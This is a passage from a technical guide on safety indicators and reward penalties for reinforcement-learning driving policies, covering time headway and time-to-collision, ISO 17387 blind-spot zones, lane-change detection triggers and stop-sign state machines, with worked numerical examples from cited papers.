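A third possibility is to measure between vehicle centres, because many simulators store each vehicle's position as its centre. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* uses a threshold of 1.2 seconds and simulated cars 5 metres long, but defines the distance only as "longitudinal". If the code measures between centres, the threshold corresponds to about 0.96 seconds of clear road at 21 metres per second, roughly the speed at which the trained policies drove.

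### Equal speeds and a short gap

Suppose the ego vehicle and the lead vehicle both travel at 20 metres per second, 10 metres apart. TTC is infinite and headway is 0.5 seconds. The lead vehicle then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the ego vehicle brakes equally hard one second later.

During that second, the lead vehicle covers 17 metres and the ego vehicle covers 20, so the gap shrinks to 7 metres. By the end of it, the lead vehicle has slowed to 14 metres per second while the ego vehicle is still at 20. From then on both lose speed at the same rate, so the gap keeps closing at 6 metres per second and disappears after another 1.2 seconds. The ego vehicle is moving at 13 metres per second when it hits the lead vehicle, which is moving at 7.

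A TTC indicator with a threshold of 1.5 seconds would first fire 0.86 seconds after the lead vehicle started to brake. Even if the ego vehicle braked at 6 metres per second squared at that instant, it would still hit the lead vehicle 1.5 seconds later. A headway indicator with a threshold of 2 seconds would have been firing since before the lead vehicle braked.

*Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* gives a formula for the gap that would have been enough:

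$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_{\text{ego}} T_r + \frac{v_{\text{ego}}^2 - v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b}$$

Here *T_r* is the reaction time and *b* is the braking rate of both vehicles. At equal speeds the second term is zero, so the safe gap is speed times reaction time. Dividing by speed shows that the headway must be at least as long as the reaction time. With a reaction time of one second, the ego vehicle needed a gap of 20 metres but had only 10.

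The rule assumes that both vehicles have equally good brakes. If the ego vehicle can brake at only 4 metres per second squared and the lead vehicle can brake at 6, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 36.7 metres at 20 metres per second, which is a headway of 1.8 seconds. At 30 metres per second, it needs a headway of 2.25 seconds. A fixed headway threshold therefore leaves less margin for weak brakes as speed rises.

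A policy penalised only for crashes may not learn to keep its distance, because its reaction time in simulation can be very short. If it chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds and its brakes are as good as the lead vehicle's, then at 20 metres per second it needs a gap of only 2 metres to avoid a collision when the lead vehicle brakes. It can therefore follow 10 metres behind throughout training without crashing. A real car has sensor and brake delays that a simple simulator may leave out, so the headway penalty is needed to make the policy leave a larger gap.

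Some researchers replace TTC with its inverse, the closing speed divided by the gap. *Control strategy for connected automated vehicles to reduce car-following risks* (2025) recommends this because TTC cannot reflect risk when the two speeds are equal. The inverse avoids infinite values in the code, but at equal speeds it is zero for any gap, so a penalty based on it still does not apply to a car following 10 metres behind another.

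### Potential danger and danger under way

*A comparison of headway and time to collision as safety indicators* (Vogel, 2003) found that headway and TTC capture different aspects of risk. As summarised in *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras* (Dikilitaş and Sayar, 2026), a short headway indicates a potentially dangerous situation even when TTC is undefined, while a small TTC indicates that a conflict is approaching. In the example above, the danger was only potential until the lead vehicle braked.

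In Dikilitaş and Sayar's measurements, short headways were far more common than low TTCs. They analysed 178 minutes of video from a fixed camera over a three-lane urban road, with 5,939 vehicles. According to the reference data, 1,855 drivers followed with a front-to-front headway below 1.8 seconds, but only 34 had a TTC below 4 seconds. Each driver is counted once, when crossing a line on the road, so the figures are not rates per time step. They still suggest that in ordinary traffic a headway penalty would apply far more often than a TTC penalty, and that a designer who gives both the same weight would mostly be training the policy on headway.

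As long as the lead vehicle isn't reversing, the closing speed cannot exceed the ego vehicle's speed, so TTC is never shorter than bumper-to-bumper headway. The two are equal when the lead vehicle is stationary. A 2-second headway check therefore fires whenever a 2-second TTC check would fire for that vehicle.

A TTC check can still flag cases that pass a headway check, because designers often give TTC a higher threshold. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second from 60 metres away has a headway of 3 seconds, so it passes a 2-second headway check but fails a 4-second TTC check. TTC also distinguishes between cases with the same headway. With a gap of 10 metres at 20 metres per second, headway is 0.5 seconds whether the lead vehicle is keeping pace or standing still.

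### From headway to a cost

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* turns headway into a graded cost:

$$c = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{T_{\text{safe}}\, v_{\text{ego}}}\right)$$

*T*_safe is the headway threshold. The denominator is the distance the car should keep, so the cost is the missing fraction of that distance. With a *T*_safe of 2 seconds, the car travelling at 20 metres per second should keep a gap of 40 metres. Its gap is 10 metres, so the cost is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. With the paper's threshold of 1.2 seconds, the cost is 0.58. When the car stops, the code replaces its speed with a tiny minimum value to avoid dividing by zero.

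The penalty is linear in headway, like the linear TTC penalty, but the policy cannot reduce it as quickly. Braking at 3 metres per second squared for 0.1 seconds lowers the penalty in the example from 0.75 to about 0.746. To remove the penalty, the car has to drop back. If it slows to 18 metres per second, it needs a gap of 36 metres, and opening the extra 26 metres takes 13 seconds. The penalty falls steadily over those 130 steps, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a reduction at the last step counts for only 27% as much as the same reduction at the start.

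The policy can also incur the cost because another vehicle moves in front of it. *Empirical study of lane-changing behavior on three Chinese freeways* found that when a vehicle changed lanes at one fast site, the median headway of the vehicle now behind it fell from 2.81 to 1.17 seconds. With a 2-second threshold, a drop like that raises the cost from 0 to about 0.42. The useful training signal comes from the steps that follow, when the policy can either restore the gap or stay close.

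The 2026 cost applies to vehicles behind the ego vehicle as well as ahead, in both the current lane and the target lane, but it always divides by the ego vehicle's speed. The headway of a vehicle behind depends on that vehicle's own speed. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and a car 15 metres behind it is travelling at 20. The follower's headway is 0.75 seconds, but with a 1.2-second threshold the formula's required distance is only 12 metres, so the cost is zero. If the ego vehicle speeds up to 15 metres per second, which makes a rear-end crash less likely, the required distance rises to 18 metres and the cost to 0.17.

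A policy can have a low headway penalty and still crash often. In the paper's medium-density traffic, a policy that started from a network trained on a simpler task had an average penalty of 0.84 per episode and crashed in 3% of episodes. A stripped-down version of the paper's method had a lower average penalty, 0.75, but crashed in 39%. One likely reason is that a crash ends the episode, so a policy that crashes early has less time to accumulate penalties. Designers should therefore compare policies by penalty per step driven. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (2026), which includes a headway margin in its risk score, also cautions that such measures don't estimate crash probability.

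### Where headway thresholds come from

The familiar headway thresholds come from advice to drivers. Liu and Selpi report that many countries tell drivers to leave at least 2 to 3 seconds. *Investigating speed-safety association* counts anything under 2 seconds as tailgating, based on the time a driver needs to perceive a hazard and react. This is the rule from the braking example, with some margin for a slow reaction.

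Regulations often set a following distance that grows with speed. A common rule requires a gap in metres of at least half the speed in kilometres per hour, which is a headway of 1.8 seconds at any speed. At 72 kilometres per hour, or 20 metres per second, the minimum gap is 36 metres, which takes 1.8 seconds to cover. Dikilitaş and Sayar trace the Turkish version to Article 101 of Turkey's Highway Traffic Regulation, which sets this distance for vehicles travelling in groups. The study of Chinese freeways cites 1.8 seconds as the German recommendation too, and treats any headway under 1 second as dangerous.

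Drivers often leave a shorter time gap than advised. Liu and Selpi compared car-following data from 12 drivers in China and 24 in Sweden. The most common time gap was between 1.5 and 2 seconds in China and between 1 and 1.5 seconds in Sweden. Drivers kept a greater distance at higher speeds, but average time gaps showed almost no correlation with speed, which supports using one threshold on fast and slow roads. However, in an earlier comparison that they cite, drivers in Southampton preferred shorter time gaps at higher speeds, just over 1.4 seconds at 30 to 49 kilometres per hour and just under 1 second at 50 to 69.

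Another weakness of setting a threshold from such data is that the same driver doesn't always keep the same headway. *Determinants of Following Headway in Congested Traffic* (Brackstone, Waterson and McDonald, 2009) describes drivers as inconsistent and names motivation and aggression among the influences. It also notes that the few studies on the subject found drivers following trucks more closely than cars, although a truck hides more of the road ahead. A threshold fitted to human behaviour would reproduce that habit in the reward.

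The share of drivers below the recommended headway depends on the road and how busy it is. *Investigating speed-safety association* used detectors in the road and found that on an average day 20% of vehicles were less than 2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. In Dikilitaş and Sayar's data, 37% of vehicles were below 2 seconds, 31% below 1.8 seconds and 5% below 1 second. They measured front to front, so the shares would be higher for the bumper-to-bumper gap. Light traffic lowers the share even if nobody drives more carefully, because many vehicles have no one close ahead.

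A threshold of 2 seconds would penalise between a fifth and more than a third of the human drivers in these two samples. That may be what the designer wants, since tailgating is risky even though it is common. But long gaps also take up road space, and Liu and Selpi cite an estimate that a road carries the most traffic at an average headway of around 1.5 seconds. The 2026 cost function avoids most of this conflict by setting a lower threshold of 1.2 seconds. A policy that keeps a headway of 1.3 seconds receives no penalty, although it breaks the half-speed rule.

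### The low-speed problem

Headway grows without limit as the ego vehicle's speed approaches zero. A car moving at 0.5 metres per second, 2 metres behind another, has a headway of 4 seconds and passes a 2-second check, which at that speed requires a gap of only 1 metre. Once the car has stopped, the check requires practically no gap, so a car that halts 10 centimetres from the next bumper receives no penalty.

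The problem is worse when the reward encourages a particular headway instead of penalising short ones. Zhu and colleagues, for example, fitted their reward for following distance to the headways in recorded motorway traffic. In a queue at a red light, a correctly positioned car has an enormous headway, so a reward of this kind treats it as being much too far back. The signalised-intersection study gives this as its reason for replacing headway with a desired distance:

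$$S^* = S_0 + v_{\text{ego}} T$$

*S*₀ is the gap to keep in stationary traffic, 2 metres in the study, and *T* is a time headway of 1.5 seconds. The desired gap is 24.5 metres at the study's speed limit of 15 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second it is 2.75 metres, so the creeping car is now too close.

The study uses this distance in a reward for efficient use of the road, with TTC as the safety term. The reward follows a log-normal curve that peaks at the desired gap, scaled so that the peak is always 1. With the study's settings, the curve for an actual gap *S* simplifies to

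$$f = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{S}{S^*}\right]^2\right)$$

The reward is 0.79 at both half and twice the desired gap. In metres, it therefore falls faster on the short side, as intended, but tailgaters still receive much of it. A car following 7.5 metres behind another at 15 metres per second, a headway of 0.5 seconds, earns 0.50. If both cars hold the same speed, the TTC penalty is zero, so the only penalty for the short gap itself is the loss of half the efficiency reward. The study also forces the car to brake hard whenever the gap falls below *d*_safe, which at equal speeds is 2 metres less than the desired gap. Its results therefore cannot show whether the reward alone would prevent tailgating.

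The same distance can also be used in a penalty. Replacing *T*_safe × speed with *S*\* in the 2026 cost gives max(0, 1 − *d*/*S*\*). The table compares the two versions, with a *T*_safe of 2 seconds in the original.

| Speed and gap | Headway | Original cost | Cost with *S*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped, 0.5 m | infinite | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 m/s, 2 m | 4 s | 0 | 0.27 |
| 5 m/s, 5 m | 1 s | 0.50 | 0.47 |
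| 20 m/s, 10 m | 0.5 s | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 20 m/s, 36 m | 1.8 s | 0.10 | 0 |

At higher speeds the versions differ mainly because *T* is 1.5 seconds in one and *T*_safe is 2 seconds in the other. Near a standstill they differ because of the fixed 2 metres, which can also penalise a small error many times. A car that stops 1.8 metres behind a queue receives a penalty of 0.1 at every step. At ten steps a second, that adds up to 30 before discounting during a 30-second red light, and a policy that cannot reverse cannot correct the gap until the queue moves. The designer can avoid this by switching the check off while the car is stationary, or by penalising the stop once instead of at every step.

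## Blind-spot checks for lane changes

A lane change puts the ego vehicle in front of drivers who were not following it before. A blind-spot check flags when the ego vehicle moves towards a lane where another vehicle is alongside or approaching from behind.

In a lane-change check, "blind spot" means the zone beside and behind a car that its mirrors do not show. The term can also mean an area hidden behind another object, such as the pavement behind a parked van. Code that reads the simulator's records can detect every vehicle beside and behind the car, so the difficulty is deciding which ones matter and when.

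The code works in four steps:

1. Detect that the ego vehicle is changing lanes, and in which direction.
2. Find the target lane, which is the lane it is moving into.
3. Test whether a vehicle in that lane occupies the zone alongside.
4. Test whether a vehicle further back in that lane is closing fast enough to arrive soon.

A yes/no version combines the results as

$$I = L \times \max(Z, R)$$

where each symbol is 0 or 1. *L* is 1 during a lane change, *Z* is 1 if the side zone is occupied, and *R* is 1 if a vehicle is closing from behind.

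The indicator needs both *Z* and *R*. A car alongside at the same speed isn't closing, so only *Z* detects it. *R* is needed for a faster car that is still behind the zone. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 25 metres per second, and a car in the target lane is 20 metres behind it at 35 metres per second. If the zone reaches 10 metres back, it is empty and *Z* is 0. But the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, so the rear time-to-collision (TTC) is 2 seconds. The car enters the zone one second later, when the ego vehicle may already be changing lanes.

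A longer zone would detect this car sooner, but it would also flag cars at the same distance that are keeping pace or dropping back.

### The side zone in ISO 17387

ISO 17387 is a widely used standard for systems that warn a driver about vehicles beside and behind the car before a lane change. Standardland's *ISO 17387* (2008), a Czech summary of a 2006 version, gives the zone's dimensions. The system must warn when all of these conditions hold:

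- Some part of the other vehicle is ahead of a line 3 metres behind the ego vehicle's rear bumper.
- All of it is behind the driver's eyes.
- All of it is more than 0.5 metres from the ego vehicle's side.
- Some part of it is within 3 metres of that side.

For vehicles alongside, the system must not warn if a larger zone is empty. This zone runs from the front bumper to 30 metres behind the rear bumper and extends 6 metres to the side. The manufacturer can choose whether the system warns about a vehicle that is inside this zone but outside the smaller one.

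A second edition, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), has replaced the first. Its list of main changes includes neither the zone dimensions nor the time limits for approaching vehicles, so the older figures probably still apply, but a designer should check them against the current text.

ISO wrote these conditions for a warning light, so a penalty that copied them would miss some unsafe lane changes. When two cars are exactly side by side, the front of the other car is ahead of the driver's eyes, so the standard doesn't require a warning. A human driver can see that car through the side window, but a policy still needs the penalty, so the penalty zone should extend at least to the front bumper.

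A penalty that copies the 0.5-metre condition literally would stop applying during the lane change, just before contact. In adjacent lanes 3.5 metres wide, two centred cars that are each 1.8 metres wide have 1.7 metres between them. Once the ego vehicle has moved 1.2 metres towards the other car, the gap is down to 0.5 metres and the condition no longer holds.

The standard also doesn't require a blind-spot warning when the ego vehicle is overtaking another vehicle and travelling more than 3 metres per second faster. If the penalty included that exemption, a policy could overtake a lorry at a relative speed of 5 metres per second and move into its lane while still alongside it, without being penalised.

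ISO defines the zones relative to the car, independently of lane markings. Simulator code can use lane numbers instead, which works better on bends but can lead it to check the wrong lane partway through a lane change. When the ego vehicle's centre crosses the line, the simulator may assign it to the new lane, and code that keeps looking up "the lane to the left" then checks the lane beyond the target lane. The program should store the target lane when the manoeuvre starts and keep it until the car has settled there.

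### Time limits for vehicles closing from behind

For vehicles further back than the 3-metre line, the standard sets a limit on time-to-collision (TTC). ISO defines TTC here as the time until the other vehicle would hit the ego vehicle "if the subject vehicle were in the target vehicle's path", so it can be calculated before the ego vehicle starts to change lanes.

The first two columns below come from Standardland. The third gives the distance at which the limit takes effect, and the last gives the steady braking the rear driver needs to avoid contact after a one-second reaction time.

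| Maximum closing speed | TTC limit | Gap at the limit | Braking by the rear driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2.5 s | 25 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 3 s | 45 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 3.5 s | 70 m | 4.0 m/s² |

The longer limits at higher closing speeds keep the required braking within a narrow range. The standard assigns a limit to each class of warning system, based on the highest closing speed that class must handle. *Human-Like Lane Change Decision Model for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) instead assigns the limits to bands of relative speed, which suits a penalty because the code can look up the limit for each approaching vehicle.

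In the example, a TTC of 2 seconds is below every limit, so the indicator fires. If the ego vehicle changed lanes immediately, the driver behind would have to brake at 5 metres per second squared after a one-second delay.

*Research on the Influence of Vehicle Speed on Safety Warning Algorithm* (2020) points out that the limits depend on relative speed and not on the car's own speed. They therefore leave no allowance for the following distance that the rear driver needs afterwards, which grows with speed. A stricter rule adds it:

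$$d_{\text{rear}} \ge \Delta v\, T_r + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2b} + v_{\text{ego}}\, T_{\text{gap}}$$

Here Δ*v* is the closing speed, *T_r* the rear driver's reaction time, *b* a comfortable braking rate and *T*_gap the time headway left once the speeds match. With a reaction time of 1 second, braking at 3 metres per second squared and a remaining headway of 1 second, the required gap in the example is 10 + 16.7 + 25 = 51.7 metres, but the actual gap is 20 metres.

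### What counts as a lane change

The simplest trigger is a command from the policy. Lee, Eom and Kwon (2024), in *AD4RL*, an early set of driving benchmarks for learning from recorded data, let the policy choose −1, 0 or 1 for a move to the right, no lane change or a move to the left. Their penalty for the vehicle behind is

$$R_4 = \lvert a_{lc}\rvert\, \min\left[0,\ 1 - \left(\frac{s^*}{d_{\text{rear}}}\right)^2\right]$$

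where *a_lc* is the lane-change command, so the term is zero whenever the car keeps its lane. The safe distance *s*\* depends on the rear vehicle's speed and the closing speed:

$$s^* = s_0 + \max\left[0,\ v_{\text{rear}}\left(t^* + \frac{\Delta v}{2\sqrt{\lvert A_{\min} A_{\max}\rvert}}\right)\right]$$

Here *s*₀ is a minimum distance, *t*\* a minimum headway, and *A*_min and *A*_max the limits on braking and acceleration. With illustrative values of 2 metres for *s*₀, 1 second for *t*\* and 3 metres per second squared for both limits, the safe distance in the example is 95 metres and the term is −21.7. If both cars were travelling at 25 metres per second, the term would be −0.82. Unlike rear TTC, this term also penalises cutting in closely at equal speed. But it has no lower bound, so it needs a cap or a small weight so that it doesn't outweigh the penalty for a crash.

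Policies that output a steering angle don't issue a lane-change command, and neither do the human drivers in recorded data, so the code has to infer the manoeuvre from other evidence. The first edition of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2008) lists the turn signal, the driver's steering input, and the car's position or sideways motion in its lane. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (2024) uses only observed behaviour and treats the car as changing lanes while its outline overlaps a lane line.

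The table compares four triggers using the lane and car widths given earlier, which leave 0.85 metres between the side of a centred car and the line. A normal lane change takes 5 seconds at a steady sideways speed of 0.7 metres per second, while a drifting car moves sideways at 0.1 metres per second.

| Trigger | Slow drift over the line | Change aborted before the line | Delay in a normal change |
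|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-change command | missed | penalised | none |
| Turn signal | missed | penalised while the signal is on | none, if the car signals |
| Sideways speed above 0.3 m/s | missed | penalised | almost none |
| Outline touches the line | detected after 8.5 s | not penalised | 1.2 s |

In the example, the line trigger fires after 1.2 seconds, when the car behind is only 8 metres away and its TTC is 0.8 seconds. The policy can still learn from this late penalty. But an approach that ends before the car touches the line gets no penalty, even if it forced the driver behind to brake.

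A turn signal works poorly as the only trigger for a blind-spot penalty. The check then penalises a car that signals and waits for a gap, as a careful driver should, but misses one that changes lanes without signalling. If the policy controls the signal, it can avoid the penalty by never signalling.

The penalty for an aborted lane change should depend on whether the policy could have detected the approaching car before starting the manoeuvre. If the car was already in range, starting was a mistake. Returning to the original lane was the correct response, and the code should not penalise it. Code that uses the size of the sideways speed but ignores its direction will penalise the return, because it counts any sideways movement as a move towards the occupied lane.

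Using sideways speed together with the line trigger detects normal lane changes early and still detects slow drift eventually. If a separate controller keeps the car centred, the check can rely on lane-change commands alone, because the policy cannot make the car drift.

### Charging the decision, each step or the completed change

A penalty on the decision applies once, at the step when the policy commands the lane change, so there is little doubt about which action caused it. But the scene can change during the manoeuvre. A car 80 metres back that closes at 20 metres per second has a TTC of 4 seconds. This is above the 3.5-second limit, so the change incurs no penalty, yet the car can arrive before a 5-second lane change ends.

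Penalising every step covers such developments, but it makes the total penalty depend on how long the manoeuvre takes. At ten steps a second and a penalty of 1 per step, a 5-second lane change penalised at every step adds up to a penalty of 50 before discounting. Making the same change in 2.5 seconds reduces the total to 25, so the policy can halve the penalty by swerving.

Penalizing the completed lane change avoids this, but the penalty comes late, as a collision penalty does. The policy can also escape the penalty by driving along the lane line and never completing the change. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* sets a separate limit on the time a car may spend on a lane line, which would rule out this behavior.

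One step after the lane-change command, Lee and colleagues measure the gap between the ego vehicle and the vehicle behind it in its current lane. This is the right vehicle to check if the simulator moves the car across within one step. If a lane change takes several seconds, the same code would measure the gap to the vehicle behind in the old lane.

Penalizing the decision to change lanes once, and again only if a new hazard appears during the manoeuvre, avoids most of these problems. The program then has to keep track of which vehicles it has already counted.

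### Lateral and rear time-to-collision

Rear TTC assumes that the ego vehicle is already in the other vehicle's path. Lateral TTC measures how soon their sides would touch:

$$\mathrm{TTC}_{\text{lat}} = \frac{g}{u}$$

where *g* is the gap between their sides and *u* is the speed at which it closes. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, describe an existing version that adds a condition: the vehicles must also overlap lengthwise at the predicted moment of contact. Otherwise the value is infinite, because one vehicle will have passed the other. A matching condition applies to TTC along the road.

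The example shows why the check must consider motion both along and across the lane. Suppose the ego vehicle moves sideways at 0.7 metres per second and starts with a side gap of 1.7 metres. After 2 seconds the car behind draws level with the ego vehicle's rear bumper, but 0.3 metres still separate their sides, so there is no rear-end collision. The side gap closes after 2.4 seconds, when the other car's front is 4.3 metres past the ego vehicle's rear bumper. Each car is 4.5 metres long, so they collide side to side. A formula restricted to motion along the lane would wrongly describe this as a rear-end collision.

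However, lateral TTC is infinite until the ego vehicle starts to move sideways, so the policy needs another measure, such as rear TTC, to decide whether to begin the lane change.

Behera and colleagues extended the two-dimensional formula to vehicles that face different directions and to lorries with trailers. They simulated 30 cut-ins by such a lorry in CARLA, 15 of which ended in sideswipes. Their measures identified 14 of the sideswipes, and the existing two-dimensional formula identified 7. The gain for ordinary cars is probably smaller, since they note that mistaking the direction of a collision matters less for short vehicles.

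Training rewards use these quantities in different ways. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LA-RL*, train a language model to choose lane changes on a simulated motorway. Their TTC terms are

$$-\frac{c_{tl}}{t_{tl}} - \frac{c_{el}}{t_{el}} - \frac{c_{nv}}{t_{nv}}$$

Here *t_tl* is the TTC to the lead vehicle in the target lane during a lane change, *t_el* is the TTC to the lead vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane, and *t_nv* is a lateral TTC to neighbouring vehicles. The *c* values are constants. Further terms penalise short distances to these vehicles and to the nearest vehicle in any direction.

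The formula has no separate term for a vehicle approaching from behind in the target lane. In the example, the lateral term covers that car only if the neighbouring region extends 20 metres back. Otherwise, only the term for distance to the nearest vehicle can include it, and that term is the same whether the car is closing or dropping back. The reward also includes a bonus for choosing a lane change, which counteracts a weak blind-spot penalty. Shu and colleagues report a 100% success rate in light traffic, but a separate planner also keeps the car's manoeuvres within safety constraints, so the result is little evidence of how well the TTC terms work alone.

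Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give front TTC a weight of 200 and lateral TTC a weight of 50. They found that plain lateral TTC had a limited effect on the trained car, which they attribute mainly to its slow reaction. They replaced it with stepped values that apply when TTC is low both along the road and sideways. As printed, that condition can miss a car travelling alongside at the same speed, because its TTC along the road is infinite.

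*CARGO*, which trains several connected cars to merge from a slip road, includes rear TTC explicitly. Leaving out the small constants that prevent division by zero, its TTC cost is

$$c_{\text{TTC}} = \sum_{q \in \{\text{front},\, \text{rear}\}} w_q\, \frac{1}{\min(\mathrm{TTC}_q,\ T_m)} \quad \text{for vehicles that are closing}$$

where *w_q* is a weight and *T_m* is a cap on TTC. In the example, the rear TTC of 2 seconds adds half the rear weight. The cap has an odd side effect. With a cap of 10 seconds, any closing vehicle costs at least a tenth of the weight, however far away it is, and the cost drops abruptly to zero when the speeds match.

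The cost also considers only the nearest neighbour in each direction, and the printed formula doesn't specify a lane. Suppose another car follows 10 metres behind the ego vehicle, in the same lane and at the same speed. That car adds no cost, but because it is the nearest, the formula leaves out the faster car 20 metres back in the target lane. A blind-spot check should look for the nearest vehicle only in the target lane.

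### Who pays when a car approaches from behind?

The same rear TTC can occur in situations where different drivers are responsible. The ego vehicle creates the danger if it moves into the path of a faster car, but if it stays in its lane at a steady speed and a faster car closes in, the driver behind has to react.

Lee and colleagues penalize the ego vehicle only when it changes lanes, because the gap behind a car that keeps its lane depends on the vehicle following it. The traffic rule in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* likewise forbids a car from impeding others when it changes lanes. The monitor checks this by requiring a minimum distance to the rear vehicle in the target lane, but distance alone doesn't show how fast that vehicle is closing. CARGO's cost has no lane-change condition, so it penalizes even a car that holds its lane and speed when another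 approaches from behind.

Penalising a policy when a vehicle approaches from behind can teach it to speed up towards the vehicle ahead. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 25 metres per second, with a lead vehicle 40 metres ahead at 20 metres per second and a following vehicle 10 metres behind at 30. If each penalty is closing speed divided by distance, with a weight of 1 and no cap, the front penalty is 5/40 and the rear penalty is 5/10, for a total of 0.625. At 26 metres per second and the same distances, the total falls to 0.55. With equal weights, speeding up lowers the total whenever both gaps are shrinking and the rear gap is shorter.

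Some rear penalty may still be justified outside lane changes. A car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the driver behind without leaving its lane, but Lee and colleagues' rear term would be zero. A cut-in can also remain dangerous for several seconds after the lane-change command, while the rear driver is still braking. A simple rule could therefore keep the rear check active for a few seconds after a lane change, and also switch it on when the ego vehicle brakes harder than the traffic ahead requires.

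CARGO has a separate measure of responsibility that addresses the same problem. A learned model predicts what could follow from each available action, and the method estimates risk from the worst of those predictions. In simplified form, for one step and one affected vehicle, responsibility is

$$\max\left(0,\ \rho(a) - \mathbb{E}[\rho(a')]\right)$$

where ρ(*a*) is the risk after the action taken, and the second term is the average risk under a safer version of the current policy. Suppose a cut-in has a risk of 0.5 and the safer policy would have had a risk of 0.1. The ego vehicle is then responsible for 0.4. If a tailgater creates a risk of 0.5 whatever the ego vehicle does, its responsibility is zero.

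This comparison also covers needless braking without a separate rule. But it depends on how well the model predicts other drivers, and in CARGO it adjusts how strongly training corrects each car. The cost still includes the rear approach, so a car that stays in its lane uses up part of its safety limit when another car closes in behind it.

*Human-Like Lane Change Decision Model for Autonomous Vehicles* separates lane changes that leave the rear vehicle undisturbed from those that are safe but "impolite" because the rear driver may have to adjust. Under its model, the car should wait if a rear-end collision is possible. A graded penalty could follow the same division, with no penalty for a polite change, a small one for an impolite change and a large one for changing lanes when the car should have waited.

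## Stop-sign and other must-stop checks

A must-stop check flags the ego vehicle if it passes a required stopping point without having stopped. A car that crosses a stop line at 3 metres per second may have rolled through, or it may have stopped 2.25 metres behind the line and then accelerated at 2 metres per second squared. Its position and speed are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the current moment can distinguish the violation from the lawful stop. The check therefore has to keep a record of the car's earlier motion, unlike time-to-collision (TTC) and time headway, which can be computed from the present scene alone.

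### The check as a state machine

Programmers usually write such a check as a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them under fixed conditions. The table gives a version with illustrative values.

| State | The code enters this state when |
|---|---|
| Approaching | a stop line lies ahead on the car's route |
| In the stop zone | the front bumper is within 5 metres of the line |
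| Stopped | speed in the zone falls below 0.1 metres per second |
| Released | the car may go |
| Crossed | the front bumper passes the line |

The indicator fires once if the car reaches "crossed" without having been released. At a stop sign, a full stop releases the car, and a separate check can cover giving way to other traffic. At a traffic light, a green light releases the car whether or not it has stopped.

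The designer has to choose four things.

The check should use the front bumper to decide whether a car has stopped before the line. In a simulator that stores each vehicle's position as its centre, a 4.5-metre car could otherwise stop with more than 2 metres of its length over the line and still pass the check.

The length of the zone before the stop line determines which stops count. If the first car in a queue stops at the line, the second stops with its front bumper about 6.5 metres back. With a 5-metre zone, the second car has to stop again at the line, as traffic law normally requires. With a 10-metre zone, its stop in the queue counts, and it can follow the first car across the line without stopping again. A 1-metre zone would penalise a driver who stops 1.5 metres short.

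A stop-sign check needs a speed threshold below which the car counts as stopped. Physics engines can report a tiny speed for a stationary car, so a threshold of exactly zero can miss a real stop. A threshold of 0.5 metres per second lets a car creep across at 0.4 without stopping. A designer who wants a visible stop should also require a minimum duration, because otherwise the car has to be below the threshold for only one time step.

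The code must clear its record of a stop once the car has crossed the line, or that stop would also count at the next sign. It must not clear the record earlier, for example if it loses track of the sign for one step while the car is waiting. Training episodes often start at random positions, so the designer also has to decide how to treat a car that starts inside a stop zone. The simplest option is to skip the check for that one line.

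The policy can save time by exploiting gaps in these settings. A car that travels at 10 metres per second, brakes at 3 metres per second squared and accelerates at 2 loses about 4.2 seconds by stopping, but only 2.3 seconds by slowing to 2.5 metres per second and rolling through.

### Why the policy needs the same memory

If the check keeps a record of whether the car has stopped but the policy doesn't, the policy can't predict the penalty. Suppose the car is 1 metre before the line and moving at 1 metre per second. It should drive on if it has already stopped and brake if it hasn't. A policy that receives only position and speed must choose the same action, or the same probabilities for each action, in both cases. If it always brakes there, the car may never get past the line, and if it always accelerates, the car rolls through without stopping.

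The critic, which predicts future reward during training, has the same problem. Suppose half of the cars in this position have already stopped, and crossing without a stop carries a penalty of 10. Ignoring other rewards, the critic predicts −5 for every car that drives on. A car that has stopped then receives 5 more reward than predicted, and one that hasn't receives 5 less. Both results follow the same action in the same observed situation, so the updates cancel on average.

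The simplest remedy is an extra input to the policy that is 1 while the car still has to stop and 0 afterwards. *Privileged to Predicted* (2023) uses a similar input for traffic lights. A network predicts from camera images whether the car is inside an active red-light stop zone, and the policy receives this prediction as a yes/no value. This is more useful than the position of a light in the image, because some visible lights apply only to other traffic. Once the program has detected that a stop sign applies to the car, it can use the car's speed to check whether the car has stopped.

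A designer can also give the policy its recent observations, use a network with internal memory, or delete the sign from the policy's map once the car has stopped. Giving the information only to the critic would correct the critic's predictions, but the policy still couldn't act on it.

*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) introduced Roach, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA, and a second policy that learned to imitate Roach from camera images. One of the camera policy's failures was not coming to a full stop at stop signs. The paper suggests, without a test result to support it, that memory would help by giving the policy a better sense of its own motion.

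Jaeger and colleagues give their policy a map image that includes stop signs, along with the car's speed and its last throttle and brake commands. These commands help show whether the car is slowing down or pulling away, but not whether it stopped or only slowed to 1 metre per second before accelerating.

### A stop-sign rule without memory

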